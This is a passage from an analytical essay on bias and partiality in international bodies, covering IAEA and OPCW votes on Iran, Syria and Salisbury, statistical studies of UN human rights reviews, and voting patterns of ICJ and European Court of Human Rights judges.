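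Iran, China and Russia objected mainly to the reporting and the procedure. In June 2026 they called the Director General's recent reports political, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. In September they said that reporting Iran "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association. The Statute contradicts the second claim, since it requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. But the sponsors had not treated this duty as binding either. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for the four sponsors, lists the occasions since June 2025 when the Board had put off its report, and presents them as patience. Because the majority could postpone the report for 15 months, the duty worked more like a bargaining tool.

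Iran and the sponsors also disagreed about the facts. Iran claimed that inspectors could not safely visit the bombed sites, but the sponsors said that the agency knew of no technical or safety reason to stay away (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Iran also feared that the United States would use the inspectors' information to choose new targets, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account. One of the sponsors had bombed the sites, so Iran had some reason to distrust the majority on this question, whatever it had hidden before. In November 2026 the Director General said that Iran had still provided neither information nor access (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

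### India's vote and the American nuclear deal

India voted against Iran in both 2005 and 2006, while it was waiting for an exemption from American limits on nuclear trade. American law barred India from most nuclear trade because it has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2005 President Bush promised to seek the exemption, which Congress had to approve.

Americans publicly linked the deal to India's votes on Iran. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handled the deal, warned on 8 September 2005 that India would face serious consequences if it disregarded American concerns about Iran. India voted for the finding against Iran 16 days later. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, said that the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran at the next meeting. The State Department described this as his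 own opinion, and India denied any connection. Stephen Rademaker, who was a senior State Department official at the time of the votes but had since left the government, said in New Delhi in 2007 that the votes had been coerced.

In 2005 India voted to declare Iran non-compliant, although its foreign ministry said the same day that India opposed such a declaration and did not regard the situation as a threat to peace. The ministry said India had voted in favour because the resolution kept the case at the IAEA and gave diplomacy more time. Less than five months later, India voted to send the case to the Security Council.

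This shows that Americans applied pressure and that India's 2005 vote did not express its view of the facts, but not that India would have abstained without the deal. India had its own reasons to oppose Iran's programme. It did not want another nuclear power nearby, and the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied Iran with enrichment technology. India voted against Iran again in November 2009, a year after the United States had completed the deal, and abstained in June 2025. Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote, and a government may find it easier to give in to pressure when the result is already certain.

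### South Korea's quiet case

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was close to weapons grade. Scientists had also separated a little under a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The Director General called the failure to report this work a matter of serious concern.

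The Board discussed the case that November, when South Korea held one of its seats, but did not vote. In summing up, the chair said that members shared the concern, but that the amounts were small, the experiments had apparently stopped and South Korea was cooperating. Nobody seriously disputed the facts, so the only question was whether to call them non-compliance. The Board made no such finding and did not report the case to the Security Council.

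South Korea's conduct justified milder treatment than Iran's. South Korea had volunteered the information and built no secret plants, whereas Iran had concealed a large programme for years. At the same November meeting, the Board declined to find either country non-compliant, and it treated the two alike until Iran resumed work on its programme the following year.

Romania's case is harder to reconcile with the Board's decision not to report South Korea. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that the communist regime had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The amount was smaller than South Korea's and the government was just as cooperative, but the Board reported the case to the Security Council for information. It did the same with Libya in 2004, while praising Libya for giving up its weapons programme. The Board could therefore have reported South Korea without punishing it.

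The Board also made no finding against Egypt after the staff reported the country's "repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities" in 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the Board closed the South Korean, Egyptian and Romanian cases after a single report from the staff. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, criticises the Board's inconsistency.

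South Korea and Egypt were close partners of the United States, which may have helped them. But Romania was also friendly to the West by 1992, and its new leaders were glad to expose the old regime. Members may also have feared setting a precedent. Britain, France and Germany had reached a new agreement with Iran in the same month as the South Korean decision, and a finding against South Korea would have made it awkward to spare Iran.

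### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a staff of inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 governments and a Conference of all members.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

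Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, neither can vote, so the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 governments do not vote to stop it. One powerful ally of the accused cannot block the inspection, as it could with a veto in the Security Council, and a government that abstains because it is afraid to take sides helps the inspection go ahead. Few international rules protect an inquiry so well, and some drafts of an AI agreement copy this one.

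No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has said in its annual reports since 2018 that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme, but has not requested an inspection.

Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. An accuser has to name a site, which may expose how it got its information. The accused can cover sensitive equipment, and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them inside the site's perimeter. It could get rid of a small stock of chemicals in that time, and an inspection that finds nothing would make it look innocent. The accused may also demand to inspect the accuser's own laboratories in return. Even a successful inspection produces only a report. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to act on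 it, so 14 governments can prevent a decision by abstaining.

### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain invited the OPCW's staff to take their own samples in Salisbury rather than request a challenge inspection in Russia. In April the staff confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok nerve agent, but did not say who had made or used it.

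Russia had meanwhile asked the Executive Council to approve a joint investigation in which Russia would take part. On 4 April six members voted for this, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, leaving the proposal 22 votes short of approval. Russia and Britain both voted, because the Convention excludes the parties only from decisions on challenge inspections. Russia's ambassador added the abstentions to the six votes in favour and claimed that 23 governments had refused to side with the West.

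The Salisbury dispute was over who had carried out the attack, a factual question that the staff had no mandate to settle. Governments had to rely on British intelligence or Russian denials, and the abstainers may have found neither sufficient. Britain later charged Russian military intelligence officers, but no international body has given a verdict. Members did agree on a more general question in November 2019, when the Conference added Novichok agents to the Convention's list of controlled chemicals by consensus, with Russia taking part.

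### Naming the perpetrators in Syria

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. After that, the OPCW's staff could still report that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who.

In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special session of the Conference, where Russia has no veto. Members voted 82 to 24 to have the staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 votes, two-thirds of those cast. Members also allowed the staff, at a state's request, to help find out who had carried out an attack on its territory, which would have covered Salisbury. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. There are legal arguments for that view, but it also served Russia's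 interests, because the Security Council was the only forum where Russia could block a finding.

The new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the places where it had made them. Twenty-nine members voted for the decision, one more than the 28 it needed. China, Iran and Russia voted against, and nine members abstained.

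Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. Eighty-seven members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

Unlike in the South Korean case, governments disagreed about both the facts and the response. Syria denied the attacks, and Russia accused the investigators of relying on Syria's enemies. Other governments may have believed the investigators but thought suspension unwise because it might end what cooperation Syria still offered. The voting record does not show whether the 34 governments that abstained doubted the findings or objected to suspension.

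Later events supported the charge that President Assad's government had hidden part of its chemical weapons programme. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in March 2025 its foreign minister told the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of the programme. The new rulers had fought Assad and had good reason to blame him, but they also took on the burden of declaring and destroying the weapons. These events don't show who bombed Ltamenah, and the investigators' report remains the main evidence on that question.

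## What statistical studies of votes show

The votes on Iran, Syria and South Korea suggest that governments go easier on their friends, but a few cases cannot show how much easier. Political scientists have therefore compared thousands of votes and official criticisms. Most of their work concerns human rights, because UN bodies have criticised far more governments over human rights than over weapons or aviation.

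Most studies find that worse-behaved governments face more condemnation, and also that states treat their friends more leniently than other governments that did the same thing. These two effects are easy to confuse, and how much each matters depends on the body and on the subject of the accusation.

### Separating friendship from agreement

A government that condemns its rivals more often than its friends may still be judging impartially, so a study of votes needs an independent measure of who was guilty. Suppose a government judges ten accusations against its friends and ten against its rivals, and condemns two friends and eight rivals. If exactly those two friends and eight rivals were guilty, the government followed the facts. If five in each group were guilty, it let off at least three guilty friends and condemned at least three innocent rivals.

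Several teams of human rights researchers grade every country each year on abuses such as torture, working mainly from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The grades are imperfect, since the State Department may favor US allies, but they do not depend on how any country voted at the UN.

Researchers can measure some kinds of friendship directly, from alliance treaties, arms sales and aid. For general political closeness they use ideal points, which are states' positions on a line, estimated from their UN votes. States that usually vote together are close together on the line. In the General Assembly, the main line in recent decades has run roughly from the United States and its closest partners to the governments that most often oppose them.

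Hug and Lukács (2013), in *Preferences or blocs?*, use a standard version of the model. The chance that state i votes yes on resolution j is

P(yes) = F(θᵢ × βⱼ − αⱼ).

Here θ is the state's position, β is how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and α is how hard it is for the resolution to win support. F converts βθ − α into a probability between 0 and 1. If F is the logistic curve, the most common choice, and a resolution has β = 2 and α = 1, a state at position 1 votes yes about 73 per cent of the time and a state at position −1 about 5 per cent. Nobody observes θ, β or α, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded votes.

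An ideal point describes how a government votes, whatever its reasons, so a government that votes with Washington because it needs American aid gets the same position as one that agrees with Washington. Some of the General Assembly votes used to calculate ideal points are also about human rights, so a study that uses ideal points to explain criticism of human rights abuses is partly explaining one set of human rights votes by another.

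### The old Commission on Human Rights

Until 2006 the UN's main human rights body was the Commission on Human Rights, a political council that could pass resolutions condemning a country. In *The Politics of Shame* (2006), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten examined which countries the Commission singled out from the late 1970s to 2001, and how severely it treated them. They compared its choices with independent ratings of repression, and with each country's political ties, its power and whether it was a member of the Commission.

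Countries with worse records were more likely to face action both during and after the Cold War. During the Cold War, the right partisan ties, power or a seat on the Commission also helped a country escape action. After 1990, these advantages mattered less, and a country's conduct and treaty commitments mattered more.

That is better than the Commission's reputation suggests, but an average over many countries can hide the most important exceptions. China avoided a resolution on its record throughout the 1990s, usually by getting the Commission to vote to take no action. Hug and Lukács also cite research showing that countries with poor human rights records were more likely than others to win seats on the Commission. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said states were seeking membership to protect themselves or to criticise others.

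Governments had a practical reason to care about the Commission's resolutions. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) asked whether condemned countries received less foreign aid. According to Hug and Lukács, they found that condemnation affected aid from multilateral lenders, such as the World Bank, but not aid that governments gave directly. Donor governments apparently kept giving aid to condemned countries, though some of them had probably voted for the condemnation.

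### How governments review one another

The Human Rights Council, which has 47 member governments, replaced the Commission in 2006. It runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member in turn receives recommendations from other governments about its human rights. The review involves no vote or verdict, but it produces far more data than any council's votes on violations.

Terman and Voeten's *The relational politics of shame* (2017) analyses 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and scores each for severity. Praise for the state or a request to share its best practices scored 1, general encouragement to act scored 2, and a demand for a change in behaviour scored 3. The reviewed states accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations and 56 per cent of the most severe.

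Their method comes close to the test of exchanged names. It compares how different governments treated the same reviewed state, and how the same government treated different states. So neither a country's generally bad record nor a reviewer's harshness with everyone can explain why the country's friends were milder than its rivals. Only about a quarter of governments speak in any given review, and friends are more likely to do so, which the method also takes into account.

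| Tie between the two states | How much milder the reviewer was, on the scale of 1 to 3 | Change in the chance that the reviewed state accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Closer ideal points, by one standard deviation | 0.13 | 6 percentage points higher |
| Formal military alliance | 0.04 to 0.06 | 1 to 3 points higher, not always distinguishable from zero |
| Reviewer buys arms from the reviewed state | 0.08 to 0.09 | Not tested |
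| Reviewer sells arms to the reviewed state | No clear effect | 5 to 6 points higher |

By the same estimates, a donor that sent a tenth of its foreign aid to the reviewed state was also about 0.06 to 0.08 points milder in its criticism.

These effects are real but small. Individual reviews typically differed from the model's prediction by about 0.5 points, nearly four times the effect of a one-step change in political closeness. Military allies also criticized each other, and Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the most severe kind from one ally to another.

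They also tested two other stakes. States with a seat on the Human Rights Council were not treated more mildly, whereas members of the old Commission were during the Cold War. Governments whose own review fell in the same year were more likely to speak in other states' reviews, but their criticism was no milder. The UN draws lots to decide the order of reviews, so this comparison is close to an experiment on whether governments soften their criticism when their own review is near. However, every state is reviewed eventually, so a government may fear retaliation just as much in other years.

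Averages can hide one-sided reviews such as Tunisia's in 2008. Of the 64 governments that spoke, more than 50 congratulated Tunisia, then a police state, on its human rights. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subject of torture. Because speaking time is limited, a state that fills the speakers' list with friends leaves less time for its critics.

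Whether allies are lenient or rigid makes a large difference to a council's verdicts. A council of fifteen, with ten honest members and five rigid allies who never convict their friend, convicts a guilty state 38 per cent of the time. If the five allies are lenient and convict a guilty friend half the time, the figure is about 86 per cent. The peer review suggests that most allies are lenient, at least when little is at stake. The review's recommendations commit nobody to sanctions, and the reviewed state can reject them, so governments may protect their friends more firmly when a verdict has consequences.

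When a friend did criticise, the reviewed state took more notice. Among the most severe recommendations, an increase of one standard deviation in political closeness raised the chance of acceptance by eight percentage points, even when the subject was the same. This fits Kydd's argument about when to believe a biased adviser. UPR Info, the non-profit group that collected the recommendations, found that within two and a half years states had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. But states probably accept the recommendations they were going to carry out anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of accepting one.

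Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that states are quick to condemn their rivals, which often provokes defiance, but are reluctant to use their influence over their friends, where it is greatest. A council could therefore reach a correct verdict with the votes of the accused state's rivals and still have little effect on that state's behaviour.

### What friends choose to criticise

*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), by Terman and Joshua Byun, examines which subjects governments raised in the same peer review. Governments tended to criticise rivals on sensitive issues that threatened the rival regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. A scale of severity would miss this difference, because a government can make firm demands of a friend about something harmless.

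Reviewed states accept recommendations on some subjects more readily than on others. Terman and Voeten found that recommendations on women, children and human trafficking were about ten percentage points more likely to be accepted than the standard category in their model, while those on migration, torture and other physical abuse were less likely to be accepted. A government reviewing an ally that tortures prisoners can thus make a sensible recommendation, such as a new programme for schoolgirls, without scrutinising the ally's prisons.

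Honest disagreement about the facts does not easily explain this evidence. A reviewer that sincerely believed its friend had a good record would have no particular reason to avoid the subjects its friend found most threatening. A more innocent possible explanation is that governments raise safer topics with friends because they expect to make progress on them. That might be good diplomacy, but a council deciding whether a state broke a rule cannot choose to ask about an easier rule instead.

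It also means that friendship between states should affect votes more under some treaties than others. Allies can be honest about a finding that a state filed a report late, because it threatens nobody's hold on power. They have much more reason to overlook a violation when the finding concerns the government's survival or the state's security.

### Blocs and governments with records of their own

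Members of the European Union often vote alike on human rights. This may be because the EU coordinates their positions, or because they have similar values and would vote that way anyway. Hug and Lukács tried to separate these explanations using 70 contested votes in the Human Rights Council between 2006 and 2010, with 64 governments taking part in at least some of them. They modeled each state's ideal point, or preferred position, using its record on torture, whether it is a democracy and how many human rights treaties it has ratified. They then tested whether membership in the EU or the Organization of the Islamic Conference shifts that point beyond what those facts predict.

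The researchers concluded that the preferences of individual states mattered more than membership of a bloc. EU members had little control over the Council in any case. They were on the losing side in 48 of the 70 votes, including 18 of the 20 on proposals from Cuba.

The 70 votes are an unusual sample. The Council adopted about three-quarters of single-sponsor resolutions without a vote, and many of the contested ones concerned general subjects, such as defamation of religion, rather than the conduct of an accused state. The study also left out abstentions, which governments often use to avoid offending either side.

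A larger problem is what Hug and Lukács count as a preference. They treat a government's record on torture as evidence of what it wants from the Council, but a government that tortures people also has a stake in the precedent a vote sets. If it votes in line with its own record, its vote may be partial even if no bloc influenced it.

Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) offer better evidence of this stake. They studied votes and sponsorship in the Council from 2006 to 2023, concentrating on backsliding democracies, where elected governments are weakening the checks on their own power. These governments still supported much of the existing international order, but they sided with autocracies against the established Western democracies on the most sensitive and intrusive human rights issues. Votes in the General Assembly showed the same pattern. Fear of scrutiny explains this better than loyalty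 to a bloc, because loyalty would also affect votes on issues that don't bring outsiders into a country's domestic affairs. Another possible explanation is that leaders who weaken courts at home sincerely object to foreign judges of any kind.

Another study points towards group influence. According to Hug and Lukács's summary, Boockmann and Dreher (2011) found that the average record of a country's peer group predicted its General Assembly votes on human rights better than its own record did. Hug and Lukács object that the peer groups came from a World Bank classification, so it is hard to see how they could influence any country's vote. The disagreement remains open, partly because the two studies cover different bodies and define groups differently.

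Governments seem to vote in the Council much as they did in the Commission it replaced. Hug's *Dealing with human rights in international organizations* (2016) compared 17 years of votes in the two bodies, and Terman and Voeten cite his work as showing that voting was as politicised in the Council as in the Commission.

### The vote on Xinjiang

On 31 August 2022 the UN's human rights office published a report on Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups. The office found serious violations and said the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. A group of mainly Western governments asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the report, not to condemn China or open an investigation.

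On 6 October the Council rejected the proposal by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China voted on its own case. If a rule had required it to recuse itself, the proposal would still have lost, by 18 votes to 17.

China's ambassador warned other developing countries that they could be the next target, and many of their governments had reason to fear the precedent. Pakistan, Sudan, Eritrea and Venezuela, which all faced criticism of their own records, voted against the debate. Indonesia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have Muslim majorities like Pakistan, also voted against it, so the victims' religion counted for less than the experiments on group loyalty might have suggested.

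A vote the next day suggests that fear of the precedent was only part of the explanation. The Council voted 17 to six, with 24 abstentions, to appoint an expert to monitor human rights inside Russia. This was more intrusive than a debate, and it was the first time the Council had appointed such a monitor for a permanent member of the Security Council. A government motivated only by fear of outside scrutiny should have opposed both proposals, but at least 13 of the 19 governments that had protected China did not vote against the one on Russia.

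The two proposals concerned different governments and different facts, since the Russian government had been closing down its domestic opposition after invading Ukraine. But China was also a much more important lender and trading partner for many of the voting governments, while Russia had little left to offer them. Both proposals received the same number of votes in favour, so the outcomes differed only because some governments abstained on Russia but voted no on China.

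Vakatova compares the Xinjiang decision with the Council's earlier debate on systemic racism in the United States. African governments requested that debate in June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. The United States had given up its seat two years earlier. The Council held the debate but then dropped a proposal for an inquiry into the United States and asked instead for a report on racist policing in general. The Council could therefore debate a great power's conduct, but it opened no inquiry into either the United States or China.

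### Aid and loans for governments with a vote

Researchers also study partiality by using aid to estimate what a vote is worth to governments that might want to buy it. The Security Council suits this research because ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms. If a country's aid rises when it joins and falls when it leaves, the change is unlikely to reflect its poverty or long-standing ties to the donor.

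Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average when it took an elected seat, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent. The increase was larger in years of important diplomatic events, which they identified by counting New York Times articles about the Security Council. Most of the extra UN aid came through the children's fund, UNICEF, where the United States has traditionally had great influence.

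In 2009, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found similar effects on lending. In data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, elected members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to have a programme with the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. They also found some evidence that elected members' loans came with fewer conditions. In a companion study, they found that elected members received more World Bank projects, although not larger ones.

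This shows that powerful governments value the goodwill of countries with a vote. It does not show that any country changed its vote in return, or that the country would otherwise have judged a case on the facts. Most Security Council votes are not verdicts, and a donor may pay for access or for quiet support in negotiations. American pressure on India before the votes on Iran was unusual because officials openly said what they expected.

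Lang and Steinert find a more direct link between money and votes. In the Human Rights Council, governments that received aid or bailouts from China were more likely to vote with China on resolutions with illiberal content. China's diplomatic and cultural programmes had no such effect. The direction of influence is less certain than in the Security Council studies, because China chooses whom to help and may favour governments that already agree with it. But if friendship alone explained the result, the diplomatic and cultural programmes would probably predict votes too.

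Lang and Steinert also find signs that the Council's resolutions have gradually become less liberal. If that is right, money can influence the rules as well as the verdicts. A state that helps to write weaker rules has less need of allies when it is accused of breaking them.

### When governments overrule their experts

The World Heritage Committee, a technical body of 21 governments under the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, decides which monuments and natural sites belong on the World Heritage List. Two expert organisations, one for culture and one for nature, first evaluate each nomination and recommend that the Committee list the site, ask for more information, send the nomination back for substantial revision or reject it. These recommendations may be wrong, but they come from specialists who do not represent governments, so they give researchers the independent measure that is usually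 missing.

*The Politicization of UNESCO World Heritage Decision Making* (2016), by Enrico Bertacchini and three colleagues, compares the experts' recommendations with the Committee's decisions from 2003 to 2012 and finds that political influence helps to explain where the two differed. When the Committee departs from the advice, it usually does so in favour of the state that nominated the site. One would expect this, because a listing brings that state prestige and tourists while the other members lose almost nothing, so each member has good reason to support the others' nominations and expect support for its own.

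Adding a site to a list is very different from finding that a state broke a rule. The Committee comes closer to such a finding when a state has failed to look after a site. In June 2021 UNESCO's staff and advisers recommended placing Australia's Great Barrier Reef on the list of World Heritage in danger. Australia, which had a seat on the Committee, objected that it had not received proper notice, and lobbied governments around the world. In July the Committee put off the decision. At the same session it removed the port of Liverpool in England from the World Heritage List because of new building on the waterfront, and Britain had no seat on the Committee.

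Differences between the cases might justify the different results. Liverpool had been on the danger list since 2012 and had ignored years of warnings, while Australia could fairly say that climate change threatened reefs everywhere and that no single government could stop it. Still, the Committee followed its experts' advice against Britain, which had no seat on the Committee, but not their advice against Australia, which did.

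The experts publish their recommendation before the governments meet, so outsiders can count how often the governments depart from it, and for whom. The human rights bodies have no such benchmark for most of their votes, so researchers must rely on ratings compiled elsewhere. A government accused of protecting a friend can then always reply that it read the evidence differently.

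## When individuals judge instead of governments

An ambassador who protects an ally on the Human Rights Council may be following orders, but judges on international courts take no instructions from their governments. Their voting records therefore show roughly how much partiality remains without such instructions.

The ICJ has 15 permanent judges, who serve renewable nine-year terms. Judges don't have to recuse themselves from cases involving their own state, and a party without a national on the bench may appoint a judge ad hoc. These rules are in tension with the maxim that no one should judge their own suit, which the ICJ's predecessor applied to the League Council in 1925. Ma and Guo explain in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (2017) that the lawyers who drafted the predecessor's statute wanted to treat the parties equally, and that one of them also wanted judges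 who could explain each side's legal system to their colleagues.

### Votes for the home state

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, studied the Court's decisions since 1946. They reasoned that if judges are unbiased, a French judge should be no more likely than a Brazilian one to vote for France. This is close to the test of exchanged names, and researchers can apply it without knowing who deserved to win.

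*Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, a draft of August 2004, reports strong evidence that judges favour the states that appointed them, and gives counts for 56 cases. Ma and Guo repeated the analysis for 18 cases that the Court decided between 2005 and 2016. In the table, a judge has a tie to a party if he or she is its national or its ad hoc appointee. The applicant is the state that brought the case.

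| Judges | Voted for the applicant | Voted for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to that party, 2004 draft | 72 of 81 (89%) | 71 of 79 (90%) |
| No tie to either party, 2004 draft | 656 of 1,356 (48%) | 638 of 1,358 (47%) |
| Tie to that party, 2005–2016 | 15 of 17 (88%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| No tie to either party, 2005–2016 | 119 of 235 (51%) | 116 of 235 (49%) |

In the cases Ma and Guo studied, only four of the 35 judges with a tie to one of the states voted against that state, and they did so only when the Court was unanimous.

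Thirty-three of those 35 were ad hoc judges, chosen by the party itself. The evidence is mixed on whether permanent judges are more independent. In the 2004 draft, permanent judges voted for their own state about 88 per cent of the time and ad hoc judges about 90 per cent. In an older count by Il Ro Suh, which Ma and Guo cite, the figure for permanent judges was only about 70 per cent.

There is usually one such judge on each side, so their votes cancel out. The outcome then depends on the other 13 or so.

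### Judges from similar states

To see whether those other judges lean towards states like their own, Posner and de Figueiredo calculated how much closer in wealth each judge's state was to one party than to the other:

wealth match = |w(judge) − w(respondent)| − |w(judge) − w(applicant)|.

Here w is the logarithm of a state's income per head. The match is positive if the judge's state is closer in income to the applicant than to the respondent. If the judge's state and the applicant are equally rich and the respondent has a tenth of their income per head, the match is about 2.3. In the draft's simpler models, a match of that size raises the estimated chance of a vote for the applicant by roughly 25 to 35 percentage points, compared with a judge whose state is equally far from both. Some of these models compare only judges who sat in the same case, so a strong claim by a rich state cannot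 explain the result. But the income figures covered only about half of the votes.

Judges also tended to favour states with political systems like their own, although the published article calls this evidence weaker. The draft combines the two effects and estimates that judges vote for the more similar state 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Military alliances are harder to assess. When the respondent belonged to NATO and the applicant did not, judges from NATO states voted for the applicant only 31 per cent of the time. But NATO members are mostly rich Western democracies, and once the researchers controlled for this, the effect of the alliance became unstable and reversed in one model. They concluded that the evidence of military bias was weak or nonexistent. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on the Court's votes from 1946 to 2015, finds instead that judges vote closely with colleagues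 from their own states' military or regional allies.

Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth or political system after 2004. The end of the Cold War may have weakened these ties, but their sample was also four to five times smaller, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They did find that judges whose countries shared the respondent's main language voted for the respondent 11 times out of 14, but 14 votes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

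More recent work links judges' votes to their states' politics. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated ICJ judges' political positions from their non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 and compared them with their states' positions in the UN General Assembly. The main division on the Court, as in the Assembly, was between more pro-Western and more anti-Western positions. Judges disagreed more often when their states were further apart in the Assembly, and judges from pro-Western states were less likely to favour anti-Western parties.

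This is consistent with the weak result on alliances. In the peer review of human rights records, similar UN votes also predicted leniency better than a formal alliance did. States can be politically close without a treaty, and allies can be at odds, as Turkey and Greece have been within NATO.

Dyevre's method leaves out unanimous decisions, in which the judges did not split along geopolitical lines. One case shows why this omission matters. The 2004 draft tentatively predicted the votes in a pending case that Yugoslavia had brought against France over NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Its model predicted an eight-to-eight tie, which the president's casting vote would break in France's favor. That December the Court, including the applicant's own ad hoc judge, unanimously held that it had no jurisdiction.

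Judges also vote differently from their governments when the Court is divided. In March 2022, the Court voted 13 to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented, as Dyevre's findings would suggest. But the Indian and Ugandan judges voted for the order, although both governments had abstained two weeks earlier when the General Assembly condemned the invasion.

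### Loyalty, conviction and selection

A judge can repeatedly vote for their own state without wanting to help it. Suppose a state's defence depends on a narrow reading of one treaty clause, and it appoints a professor who has argued for that reading for thirty years. She votes for the state, but she would have accepted the same argument from the other side. Although she is impartial, the composition of the bench still favours the state, because the state chose a judge who already agreed with its argument.

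Posner and de Figueiredo describe two other possible sources of bias besides this selection effect. Most ICJ judges have spent their careers as diplomats or legal advisers for their own country, and may find it hard to see a dispute from another country's perspective. Judges may also worry about their next job, since their government can refuse to support their re-election or to offer them a post afterwards. This should matter more to judges from authoritarian states, who may have fewer alternatives if they displease their government.

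Voting records cannot separate these causes, and Ma and Guo say that they have not shown conscious bias. The cause matters for court design because a single long term without re-election removes one reason to please a government, but does nothing about a judge whom the government chose for her known opinions. For that problem, Ma and Guo discuss a proposal that each state deposit the names of three possible ad hoc judges before any dispute arises, so that it could not pick a judge to suit its case. They object that ad hoc judges exist partly to reassure the parties, and would reassure a state less if it had less say in choosing them.

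Permanent judges must win a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, which vote separately and without a veto. This should filter out the most obvious partisans, but it also leads states to compete diplomatically over who sits on the Court. By custom, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council long had a judge on the Court, except China between 1967 and 1985. Britain lost its place in 2017 and Russia in 2023.

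Such changes can decide cases. In 1962 the ICJ narrowly agreed to hear a complaint by Ethiopia and Liberia about South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. By 1966 the Court's membership had changed, and it dismissed the complaint on the president's casting vote.

### One national judge on a larger panel

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against European governments. The judge elected for the accused state always sits in the case, usually on a panel of seven, or of 17 in the most important cases. *The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008), a study of the judges' dissents, found that these national judges were more likely than their colleagues to side with their own government, though their votes rarely changed the result. It also found some evidence that insecure careers contributed to this bias. In 2010 the member states replaced the judges' renewable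 six-year terms with single terms of nine years.

Voeten found no evidence that the other judges favoured governments that were culturally or politically close to their own. The judges differed mainly in how much freedom they thought any government should have in applying human rights. Judges from former communist countries were, if anything, harder on their own governments and on other former communist states. These findings are more encouraging than those from the ICJ, perhaps because most Strasbourg cases pit an individual against a government and no other state has much to gain or lose.

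Panel size largely explains why national judges so rarely decided the result. A single judge changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split. The table gives the chance of an even split if the others decide independently and each has a 70 or 90 per cent chance of finding a violation.

| Size of panel | Even split if each finds a violation 70% of the time | Even split if each finds a violation 90% of the time |
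|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 18% |
| 7 | 19% | 1.5% |
| 17 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

A partisan judge is therefore more likely to change the outcome on an arbitration panel of three than on a court of 17, where the other judges can usually outvote them. But *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* points out that judges form coalitions and influence each other when they deliberate, so one committed national judge may sway the rest of the court. In some courts, the professional staff also significantly influence decisions.

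Enlarging a panel does not help if the share of biased judges stays the same. If two judges on a panel of seven always acquit and the other five are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority convicts a guilty state 53 per cent of the time. If six judges on a panel of 21 always acquit and the rest are equally accurate, the figure is 52 per cent. Enlarging the ICJ would therefore reduce the influence of the two judges with a tie to the parties, but not the influence of the wider political division that Dyevre found.

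### Ski jumping and figure skating

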